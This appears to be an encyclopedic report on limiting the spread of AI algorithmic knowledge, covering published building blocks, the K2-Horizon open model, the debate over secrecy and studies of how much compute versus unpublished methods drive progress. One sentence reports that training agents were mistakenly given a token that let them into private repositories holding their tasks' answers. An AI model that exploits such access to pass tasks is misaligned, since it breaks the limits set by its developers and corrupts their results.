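# Controlling access to AI algorithms when the building blocks are published

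## What counts as algorithmic knowledge in AI?

Algorithmic knowledge in artificial intelligence (AI) is knowledge of the designs, training methods and engineering practices used to turn computer chips and data into a working model. Researchers at universities and companies have published most of the methods behind today's systems in papers that anyone can read, usually a technique or two per paper. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, keep some of their newer methods secret. Controlling access to AI algorithms means limiting who learns such methods, whether through a researcher's decision not to publish, a company's secrecy, a law or a treaty. The stakes are highest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that would match or exceed people across nearly all intellectual work.

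Analysts usually divide the inputs to an AI system into compute, data and algorithms. Compute is processing power, which comes from specialised chips. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the usual measure of a project's size. Data is the text, images and other examples from which the model learns. Algorithms are the methods for using compute and data. They are also the easiest of the three to pass on, because some can be explained in a conversation.

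### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple connected processing units. The strength of each connection is an adjustable number called a weight. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the developer has the network predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after wrong predictions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The second stage, post-training, turns the resulting "base model" into something useful. Developers train it further on selected examples, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalizes it for bad ones. The reward can be based on people's preferences between answers or, for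 mathematics and code, on a check of whether the answer is right. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

Developers make choices at every step of building an AI model, such as which web pages to discard, how to arrange the layers, how large each adjustment of the weights should be, and which tasks to reward. Good choices can save a developer most of its computing bill, and rivals would like to know what they are.

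### Algorithmic insights

The most careful attempt to define algorithmic knowledge is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND. It defines an "algorithmic insight" as any novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system's efficiency, performance or other desirable qualities. The paper sorts insights according to when developers apply them.

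- **Pretraining and training-time insights** change what a developer trains or how. The standard example is the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Its "attention" mechanism lets the model pick out which words in a passage bear on which others, and it handles them in parallel where earlier designs went word by word.
- **Post-training insights** improve a base model after the expensive part is over. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one: people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer.
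- **Inference and deployment insights** make a finished model cheaper, faster or better in use. In speculative decoding, for instance, a small model drafts the next few words and the large model only checks the draft, which takes less time than writing it.

The categories overlap somewhat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, under both the first heading and the third. This overlap matters less than what they exclude altogether. They leave out chips, raw datasets and model weights, but they count methods for cleaning and selecting data, so a filter that separates good web pages from bad ones is an insight, while the filtered pages are not. This distinction between methods and data is contested, because much of what the field calls algorithmic progress may be progress in data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver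 of AI progress* argues that better data accounts for most of it, and calls the usual name "probably a bit of a misnomer".

RAND's definition also excludes general knowledge that is already public, unless a company has built it into its own implementation. That exclusion makes sense in a manual for security teams, who have no reason to guard public information. This report is about what outsiders can build from published techniques, so it uses "algorithmic insight" for both public and secret knowledge.

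### The forms that knowledge takes

A single insight can exist as a published idea, working code, part of an unpublished recipe, a person's skill, and a trace in a model's weights. The work left for a newcomer depends on which of these they get.

A published idea is the most portable kind of algorithmic knowledge. Some insights fit in a few lines of pseudocode, and participants in RAND's expert workshop thought that even the transformer's attention mechanism could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. An idea still has to be implemented in code, however, and a complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines. Someone who has only read the paper may therefore need months of engineering to catch up with someone who has the code.

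The next kind of algorithmic knowledge is the recipe, which is the combination of techniques, settings and data choices that a developer uses for a real model, together with the experiments that led to it. Every technique in a recipe can be public while the combination stays secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a company whose recipe reaches a given capability with much less compute than its competitors need, and they value it at hundreds of millions of dollars in saved compute. Real developers also keep such knowledge secret. When the independent evaluator METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate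 other AI developers". Outsiders therefore know that the company believes it has valuable unpublished know-how, but not what that know-how is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar situation across the industry, where a few developers are very open about their methods but the public and policymakers know little about how most of the advanced models are developed.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by practice and that written descriptions do not convey. An engineer who has managed several large training runs may recognise from the early numbers that one is about to fail, but be unable to explain exactly how they can tell. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues more generally that training on large amounts of compute is a hard engineering problem in its own right and requires talented researchers. Tacit knowledge spreads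 mainly when people change jobs.

Model weights are more a product of algorithmic knowledge than a statement of it. Someone who has the weights can run the model without understanding how it was made. Access to the weights can still reveal some of the methods behind them. Anyone with the file can see how the layers are arranged, for example, but would find it much harder to recover the rules for choosing the training text.

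Products also reveal algorithmic knowledge. Once companies began selling models that visibly work through a problem before answering, every competitor knew the approach was worth trying. A subtle training technique, though, may leave no visible sign in the product.

### Stealing a model and stealing a method

Someone who steals the weights of a frontier model can use and fine-tune it immediately, without a research programme, if they have the chips to run it. But the weights give them only that model, so when its developer releases a better one, they have to steal again to catch up.

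Someone who steals an algorithmic insight gains a better way to train future models, but no model to run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use RLHF as an example. A rival that obtained the core of the technique before its publication could have made all its later language models far more usable. They judge some insights more valuable than any single model because an insight adds to the capacity to build frontier AI.

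The value of a stolen insight depends on what else the thief has. A pretraining recipe is worth little to a group without many chips, suitable data and engineers who can carry it out, although the group might sell it to someone better equipped. Post-training and inference insights take far fewer resources to use. A small team can apply them to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and improve a system it could never have trained. Insights also lose their value, sometimes within weeks, as other people discover the same thing or something better. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues base these arguments on examples and expert opinion, and do not quantify the damage from any particular theft.

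Distillation complicates the contrast, because it needs neither the weights nor the methods. A developer can collect a strong model's answers and train a weaker model to imitate them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who trained highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation requires a stronger model to copy, so it cannot by itself take a developer past the frontier, but it helps those behind catch up.

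### Effective compute

Since better methods save compute, researchers measure them in compute. Epoch AI explains the idea with a graph. Draw a line showing how capability rises with training compute under the current methods. A new technique shifts the line to the left: the same capability now takes fewer operations. The old requirement divided by the new one is the efficiency factor, and

effective compute = efficiency factor × training compute.

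Suppose a certain result takes 10^26 operations today and efficiency triples every year. The same result takes a third as many operations (about 3.3 × 10^25) after one year and a ninth as many (about 1.1 × 10^25) after two. A developer that still uses the full 10^26 after two years gets a result that would have taken 9 × 10^26 with the old methods. The starting figure is realistic, since Kaplan puts most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 at or below 10^26 operations. The tripling is a round number that corresponds to the finding of *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Other estimates of the rate are well above and below it.

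By the same calculation, at a threefold yearly efficiency gain, a group with a tenth of the leader's compute could match today's result in about 2.1 years, and a group with a hundredth in about 4.2. Both estimates assume that the group learns of the improvements as they are made. A group that is cut off from them, and finds none of its own, will still need 10^26 operations however long it waits. Most of the case for keeping algorithms secret, and most of the worry about publishing them, depends on this difference between groups that get the improvements and groups that don't.

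*Algorithmic progress in language models* breaks the quantity down further. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D the number of word fragments in the training text, so a model with 10^11 weights and 10^13 fragments takes about 6 × 10^24 operations. An insight can have the same effect as enlarging the model or adding more text. The two effects multiply, so their growth rates add. The general idea is a few years older. OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) compared the compute used to train a 2018 model with the compute needed to scale up 2012 methods to the same performance.

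Some techniques help more the more compute one has, so a single efficiency factor does not fit everybody. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares a modern transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern continues, the publication of the transformer helped companies with large data centres far more than a hobbyist who read the same paper. However, the experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations, a hundred-millionth of the scale in the worked example, so the size of the effect for frontier models is an extrapolation.

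### The problem of the sum

Nearly all the examples of valuable insights that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list are published papers. One, from 2014, gives a better rule for adjusting weights. Another, from 2016, saves memory during training by recalculating some numbers instead of storing them. The transformer paper of 2017 reported its main results on translation. Other papers showed how to train with less precise arithmetic, how to learn from human preferences and, in 2020 and 2022, how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. A reviewer could reasonably have judged each of these papers harmless, yet together they describe a large part of how to build a modern language model. In the same way, a long series of papers, each harmless by itself, might add up to a design for AGI that none of their authors would have agreed to publish whole.

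## Can an advanced AI system be assembled from published parts?

A competent team with enough computing power can now build a capable language model from public sources. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes one of the best-documented examples. The team released six finished models, 380 saved versions from different points in training, 21.6 terabytes of training data, the logs of 58 training runs and 17 code repositories.

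The largest of the six has 375 billion weights. It scored 65.3 on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of multi-step work with software tools, against 64.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and 71.6 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, it scored 8.6, against 22.9 for Terra and 16.9 for Sonnet 5. Both companies have stronger models than these, so the K2 team's model is good but some way behind the frontier. Most of its design comes from earlier papers, which the team cites.

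### The published parts

The model is a transformer with refinements from later papers. A 2020 paper supplied the design of the layers between the attention steps, a 2021 method encodes word order, and a 2023 method saves memory. These papers describe a kind of network but don't specify its dimensions. For three of its smaller models, the K2 team copied the number of layers, their width and the arrangement of the attention mechanism from Qwen3, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

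Scaling laws are equations, fitted to small training runs, that predict how well a larger run will go. They help a developer choose the size of the model and the amount of training text. OpenAI researchers published influential scaling laws in 2020, and DeepMind researchers revised them in 2022. The general form of the equations is public, but the numbers in them depend on the data, so a developer has to fit its own. The K2 team trained 33 small models for each mixture of text it considered, then extrapolated to models about 20 times larger, trained on about 340 times as much text.

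Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each word fragment, or token. The model can store a lot of knowledge without using all its weights at every step. Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google published a version for language models in 2017, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published one with more, smaller experts in 2024. The K2 team's largest model follows DeepSeek's design. In most layers, the router picks eight of 192 experts, so the model uses only about 23 billion of its 375 billion weights at a time. The team still ran its own experiments to test whether a model with more experts needs a different learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. The results were noisy and showed no clear trend.

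The team filtered its data with a method that NVIDIA researchers published in 2024. Three small public classifiers score every web page, and the highest score sets the page's quality tier. The team ran this on 7.75 billion documents, and about a seventh of the text reached the top tier. The classifiers can rank pages, but a developer still has to work out how much web text to mix with mathematics, code and worked examples.

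Preference training was developed next. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published the basic method in 2017, and Stanford researchers published a simpler one, direct preference optimisation (DPO), in 2023. DPO trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete DPO stage for a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers released the answer pairs and the code. They still had to try a range of learning rates, because theory gives little guidance on post-training.

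Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is newer. In 2024 DeepSeek researchers published a widely used algorithm for it, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same problem several times, a checker scores each attempt, and the developer calculates

advantage = (attempt's score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores.

If one of four attempts succeeds, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the successful attempt's words more likely and the others' less likely. If all the attempts get the same score, the model can't learn from them, and the K2 team discards the group.

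The algorithm is short, but it needs a large supply of problems with trustworthy checkers. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists more than a dozen kinds of training task, from office work to software engineering, and states that the model makes 16 attempts at each problem. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes good environments with reliable checkers as a requirement for further progress. Xiaomi released some of its environments, along with the training software.

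Agent scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it run commands, search the web and carry a task through many steps. Researchers at Princeton and Google published an early version, ReAct, in 2022, and there are now several open-source packages. More elaborate scaffolding coordinates several models. *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained to plan workflows of up to five steps and divide the work among Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Anyone who copied this design would need access to those three models, and the companies that own them could refuse it.

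The last part is training code, which splits a model too big for one chip across hundreds or thousands of chips. OpenAI did not release the software that trained GPT-3 in 2020, but NVIDIA had published its own package, Megatron-LM, in 2019 and kept extending it. The K2 team uses Megatron-LM for reinforcement learning and wrote its own pretraining framework, which is now also public.

### What a reader would still lack

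*K2-Horizon* is unusually complete. It notes that developers of open-weight models rarely release the data or explain their decisions. But even with this much documentation, another team could not reproduce the model automatically.

One gap is data. The K2 team released its pretraining text, but not the 1.17 trillion tokens of documents and recorded agent sessions it used in later stages. For those, it released only the programs that generate the data. Running these programs requires strong models to write tasks and demonstrate solutions, and the team used other developers' open-weight models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Open-weight models also helped produce the pretraining text, of which about 10 trillion tokens are synthetic. The team therefore assembled its models from both published methods and other developers' finished models, and a newcomer with only the methods would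 have a much harder job. Some projects do release all their data, including the Swiss model *Apertus 1.5* (2026), whose training datasets are all available for download.

Builders may also lack the right settings, because a choice that works in a small experiment can be wrong for a large model. The K2 team compared three mixtures of text by training a model of 1.5 billion weights on each. The mixture heavy in worked examples scored best, at 40.5, and the one heavy in web text scored worst, at 36.6. The team's scaling laws predicted the opposite order for a model of about 31 billion weights, with 57.4 for the web-heavy mixture and 55.1 for the one heavy in worked examples. The team followed this prediction, probably rightly, but did not check it by training large models on all three mixtures. Published settings can also be wrong for another model. The team first planned to copy the batch size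 of DeepSeek-V3 (the amount of text a model processes between updates to its weights), but halved it after its own experiments.

Papers also tend to leave out failures. The K2 team's account of its own failures gives some idea of what other papers omit. During pretraining of the largest model, engineers or their monitoring software had to go back to an earlier saved version 40 times. In one case, the model's prediction error jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team repeatedly restarted from a version saved shortly before, and the error jumped again at nearly the same step each time. Going back 3,500 steps solved the problem, but similar ones appeared later, and the system restarted more than forty times from a single saved version before a deeper rollback got it through. The report can explain why the software leaves an engineer to decide how far to go back, but readers can't acquire the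 engineer's judgement from it.

The training environments also caused problems. In all the team's recorded coding sessions of one type, the project was in a folder called "workspace", and the model learned to look for it there. When the project was in a different, unspecified location during an evaluation, the model used twice as many commands and its pass rate fell by 40%. The team also gave its agents an access token for the code-sharing site GitHub that mistakenly let them into the team's private repositories, where they could find the answers to their tasks. A team that had read only the GRPO paper would not know to expect either problem.

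Training such a system also requires compute. The rule from the previous section, counting only active weights, gives about 6 × (2.36 × 10^10) × (1.51 × 10^13) ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations for pretraining the largest K2 model. That is a fiftieth of Kaplan's 10^26 ceiling for most of 2026's Claude models, but still far beyond a hobbyist's means. Ettinger and colleagues trained their model of 32 billion weights in about 56 days on 1,024 chips, which they price at $2.75 million, excluding their earlier research on smaller models to work out the recipe.

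A university, a company or a government-backed project can afford this, and more of them are doing it. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model of 250 billion weights, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller mixture-of-experts model trained from scratch on AMD's chips. Researchers can also build new designs from public parts. For *SwaFlow* (2026), a team trained an experimental kind of language model on Olmo 3's published text with open-source training code.

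### One trick or many parts?

People argued about what an AGI design would look like before any of these models existed. The December 2015 essay *Should AI Be Open?* imagined a careful researcher, Dr. Good, who discovers the principles of AI and publishes them before finishing the safety work. A "Dr. Amoral" downloads the plans, puts them into his supercomputer and switches it on. In this story the plans are complete, so Dr. Amoral only has to read them to be able to build the machine.

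The computer scientist Bill Hibbard disagreed in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He argued that the first human-level AI would need computing resources that only a few institutions have, and that governments could detect a secret project by its use of resources and its dealings with the outside world. A few days later Ben Goertzel, a founder of the open-source AGI project OpenCog, published *Transparent AGI* (2016). He credits Hibbard with observing that the argument over openness depends on what one expects an AGI design to be like.

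Goertzel accepted that there is a reasonable case for secrecy if AGI is a fairly small and simple design, so that anyone who "knows the trick" can do far better than everyone else, and if one trusts the people who hold the secret. He thought it more likely that the first powerful AGI would combine many different software components. Such a system would take years of gradual work, during which employees change jobs and companies fail to keep their secrets. He doubted that government laboratories would do better, because there are so many spies. A system with many parts also gives outsiders more to contribute, since academics and hobbyists can perfect components that no company finds profitable. Goertzel, Hibbard and several colleagues had already made that point in iCog Labs' *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, where they argued that no company or government laboratory could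 match the range of people in a large open-source project.

Language models have developed more as Goertzel expected. The parts the K2 team lists date from 2017 to 2026 and come from Google, NVIDIA, DeepSeek, Alibaba and several universities, none of which invented them all. Newcomers also contribute, as the K2 team did by applying the mixture-of-experts idea to part of the attention mechanism. The resulting model performed nearly as well as a conventional one trained on the same data, with about a seventh as many active weights.

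Goertzel was less right about secrecy and about who would lead. Companies deliberately published many of the parts, so there was no secret to leak. The full recipes of the leading closed models remain unpublished, even though these are complex systems that took years and many employees to build. He also suspected that open development would produce the better AGI, but so far the strongest models are closed. Hibbard's point about computing resources has held up better, at least for the first model to reach a new level. Hibbard later added, in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, that algorithms alone would give "bad guys" little advantage, because their systems would also need data about the world, and gathering it would expose them. But the K2 team got much of its data from existing web collections and from models that anyone can download,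 neither of which requires the kind of conspicuous activity Hibbard had in mind.

The compact-trick view remains plausible, however. Many of the parts are compact, such as GRPO's one-line formula, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this typical of valuable insights. They doubt that a company can rely on guarding just a few "crown jewels". AGI might also require all the public parts plus one short idea that nobody has published, in which case both views would be partly right. A leak of that idea would be more dangerous because so much of the design is public, and many teams would already have everything else in place.

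### Reviewing papers one at a time

It is difficult to control a design made of many parts by reviewing papers individually. Suppose a reviewer approves any paper that reduces the compute needed for a given result by 20% or less. If the reductions are independent, ten papers at the limit leave 0.8^10, or about 11%, of the original requirement, so the reviewer can follow the rule and still approve a roughly ninefold reduction. A 5% limit would only slow this down, since 45 papers would together give a tenfold reduction.

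Some combinations also do things that none of their parts can do. Reviewers of the mixture-of-experts paper in 2017 could not have considered how it would work with a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2024. By the time someone reviews the later paper, nobody can withdraw the earlier one. A researcher asked to withhold the later paper can fairly object that it adds only one modest technique, which another group would probably find anyway. To catch the combination, a reviewer would have to know what the finished design looks like, and nobody knows what a finished AGI design looks like.

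The usual reply is that published papers are not enough to build an advanced system, because combining their methods is the hard part. The K2 team's experience supports this. Most of the trouble it describes came from making known methods work together at scale, and banning any one of the papers it cites would probably have changed little. On this view, a reviewer who approves a paper on a single technique releases information that few people can use.

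Developers also publish integration work. *K2-Horizon* comes with the training software, the logs and the exact error levels at which the monitoring system restarts a run, and some of its advice is addressed to new teams. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* presents its recipe as a "reusable path" for countries whose languages other models serve badly. If integration is the hard part, documents like these save a newcomer more work than a paper on a single technique does. A reviewer who looks only for dangerous new techniques could approve them, since most of the techniques in them are already public.

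## How much do unpublished methods add to a leading model?

If leading models owe most of their ability to secret methods, a rival with the same chips and all the public papers should still do much worse. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this by comparing how much performance different developers get from the same amount of compute. They attributed 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, which leaves little to attribute to secret methods. Ten months later, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities, and published internal Anthropic figures.

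### A comparison of 809 models

Mertens and colleagues collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most of them open-weight models from a public leaderboard. For each model they recorded the training compute and the score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, with a correction for lucky guesses. They then fitted this equation:

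log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds of a score y are ln(y ÷ (1 − y)), which is zero at 50% and grows without limit as the score approaches 100%. For a model that scores 50%, ten times as much compute raises the log-odds from 0 to 0.79, a score of about 69%. The next tenfold increase brings the score to about 83%, and the one after that to about 91%.

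The period effect measures how much better later models did than earlier ones with the same compute, and so captures progress shared by the whole field. The developer effect is the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder is specific to each model. Since an effect of 0.79 is equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, an effect of size E is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(E ÷ 0.79). The period effect between the first and last parts of the sample was 0.69, so shared progress was equivalent to about 7.5 times as much compute.

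Developers differed by more than that. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as the small developers used as the baseline, while Microsoft and NVIDIA got about 60 times as much. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. Among the major developers' models, one at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, even after the researchers adjusted for developer and release date.

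These factors look small next to the growth in compute at the frontier. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, scored 30.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last, scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. In a breakdown of that rise, the roughly 5,000-fold growth in compute between the two models contributed +2.9, more than the whole improvement. Shared progress added 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta added 0.3. GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards, which subtracted 1.3.

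The results are different for small models. Google's Flan UL2 scored 16.6% with about 10^23.1 operations, and NVIDIA's Minitron 4B later scored 18.0% with about 10^21.4, a fiftieth as many. Shared progress and company advantages contributed about equally to that reduction. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, they found that the compute needed to reach a score of 15% had fallen about 8,000-fold.

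### How much of the secret sauce is secret?

A developer effect covers everything that a company does consistently better than others, and much of that is neither secret nor a method. Mertens and colleagues mention high-quality datasets, good engineering and "teacher models", the stronger models used in distillation. NVIDIA made Minitron 4B, for example, by cutting down a finished model of 15 billion weights and retraining what was left on the larger model's outputs, and it published the technique. The compute figure for Minitron 4B, 10^21.4 operations, seems to cover only the retraining. It is enough to train a model of 4 billion weights on about 100 billion tokens of text, far less than the larger model needed. Some of NVIDIA's apparent sixtyfold advantage therefore comes from compute it had already used to train the larger model.

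The study's estimates are also least precise for the companies whose unpublished methods are of most interest. OpenAI's estimated efficiency advantage over small developers is about tenfold and Anthropic's is about ninefold, but the standard errors are nearly as large as the effects. For OpenAI, a rough 95% range runs from a fifth of the small developers' efficiency to more than 500 times it, which is too wide to show whether OpenAI had a large secret advantage or none.

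The size of the compute effect also depends on which models are included. For the 61 larger models from major developers, the coefficient is 0.47 instead of 0.79, so a tenfold increase in compute raises a score of 50% only to about 61%. The period effect in that group is 0.80, so by the paper's formula shared progress is worth 10^(0.80 ÷ 0.47), or about 50 times as much compute. This number is very rough because the group has so few models. Even with the lower coefficient, compute would account for about two thirds of the rise from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, so the main finding still holds, though less strongly.

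Secret methods could also account for some of the variation that the regression doesn't explain. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores and the developer's identity explains 14%, while 47% is unexplained. The regression assumes that each company's advantage stays constant over the whole period. If a company discovered something valuable in 2024 and used it in two models, most of the benefit would be counted as unexplained variation specific to those models.

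### Estimates of yearly progress

The 7.5-fold shared gain took a little over a year and a half, or about 3.5-fold a year. Other researchers have found lower and higher rates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts many tests on a single scale and estimates about sixfold a year.

| Estimate | Basis | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1× |
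| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Text prediction by models from 2012 to 2023 | 2.8× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Exam scores, 2022 to 2025 | about 3.5× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Many benchmarks combined | about 6× |

Some of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. Post-training greatly improves a model's benchmark scores but does little for its ability to predict text, so estimates based on benchmarks include improvements that estimates based on prediction leave out.

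*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the lowest estimate. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT removed one modern component at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. For most components, the increase was less than twofold. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the older LSTM design with the transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the actual combined improvement was 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for changes they had not tested still left the total below 100-fold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated the gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold.

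Gundlach and colleagues think that innovations that pay off only at large scale explain most of the gap. They extrapolated their results to the size of typical notable models in 2023, about 10^22 operations, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. The transformer accounts for a factor of 352. Another factor of 3.7 comes from the 2022 correction to the scaling laws that Kaplan helped develop in 2020, which favoured smaller models trained on more text. Together the two factors multiply to about 1,300, or 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. This estimate depends on a long extrapolation from very small models, and slightly different scaling behaviour in the LSTM would change it a lot. Both innovations were public, so the two biggest improvements of the decade gave nobody a lasting private advantage.

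Because efficiency gains depend on scale, a yearly rate of improvement is hard to interpret. Suppose developers discover nothing new but keep training larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage increases with size, but doesn't grow at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. Much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may therefore come from growing budgets rather than new ideas.

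Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues more broadly in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (2026) that the term "algorithmic progress" lumps together a few one-off design changes, ordinary engineering to cut costs, better data, and new abilities that one can't sensibly express as a saving in compute. Using a single halving time for all of these suggests a regularity that may not exist. The average rate is also not much use to someone deciding what to keep secret, since it doesn't show which kind of improvement a rival is missing.

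Companies probably calculate their own rates differently. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that they compare each new model with the previous one. In an invented example, a company uses 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model that would have taken 10^26 with its methods from a year earlier, a gain of about 3.3-fold. Testing the new methods at the old model's smaller scale might show a gain of 2.5-fold. Scale-dependence inflates the figure only slightly here because compute has grown threefold rather than a millionfold. Davidson suspects that the rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies come from calculations like this. If so, scale-dependence is not a good reason to dismiss them.

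### Kaplan's figures

Kaplan's ceiling of 10^26 operations applies to most of 2026's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, points out that the largest models could still exceed the ceiling, since it applies only to "most" models.

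Mertens and colleagues put the training compute of GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, at about 4 × 10^27 operations. If that is right, Anthropic built much stronger models about a year later with at most a fortieth of the compute. A fortyfold gain in efficiency takes about three years at 3.5-fold a year, or about two years at sixfold. Either progress has been faster than these estimates, or the figure for GPT-4.5 is too high. It could well be too high, because it comes from an independent website that estimates the size of proprietary models, and Kaplan says that public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high.

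The researchers anticipated this problem and repeated the analysis without the website's estimates. Without them, the best late model is DeepSeek-V3, which scored 73.2% with about 80 times Llama 2's compute. Scaling contributes 1.5 of the 1.8 rise in log-odds. (The paper's table gives the rise as 2.5, but that figure was apparently copied from the GPT-4.5 version.) Compute still accounts for most of the rise, so the uncertainty about one model doesn't explain the disagreement with Kaplan.

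The choice of models explains more of it. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no data on the compute used while answering. They report that including these models makes frontier progress less dependent on scale, although scale remains the largest factor. Kaplan's data, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), show how much the exclusion could matter. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than OpenAI's reasoning model o3, yet scored 137 against o3's 149. Mertens and colleagues use GPT-4.5 as the end point of frontier progress, but this large model was soon surpassed by o3, which had weaker pretraining and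 better reinforcement learning.

MMLU-Pro probably also exaggerates the role of compute. It is a broad exam that mostly tests knowledge, which a model gets from pretraining on a lot of text. When the researchers repeated their analysis with difficult mathematics problems, shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold and the spread within companies from 41-fold to 186-fold. But the share of frontier performance that they attributed to compute hardly changed, at 73–75%. The tasks on which 2026's models improved most, such as long software projects, resemble MMLU-Pro even less than mathematics does, and the study has no data on them.

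The dates matter because the pattern of progress changed after March 2025. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published how well 13 OpenAI models predicted text after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score nearly the same on this measure despite being almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the prediction error then began to fall about seven times as fast in early 2026.

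That change may have causes other than better algorithms. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research and a larger compute budget all at once. If so, the sudden improvement comes partly from compute, and the rate should fall again once the accumulated research has been used.

Internal data would help, but might not settle the matter. METR saw much of Anthropic's confidential evidence and reported that a lot of it had several plausible interpretations, and that the company's own researchers were also unsure which was right. Kaplan's 10^26 includes only the operations used to train a released model, and companies use a great deal more compute on experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress in algorithms as proportional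 to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Doubling labour alone would then speed up progress by 46%, while doubling both inputs would double it. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. So even when a company's progress comes from better algorithms, it may have needed its chips to develop them.

Mertens and colleagues are probably about right for conventional language models up to early 2025, and Kaplan is for Anthropic's models since then. They disagree mainly because the Mertens study ended just as reinforcement learning was becoming a large source of improvement, and excluded the models that used it most.

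### The value of a secret

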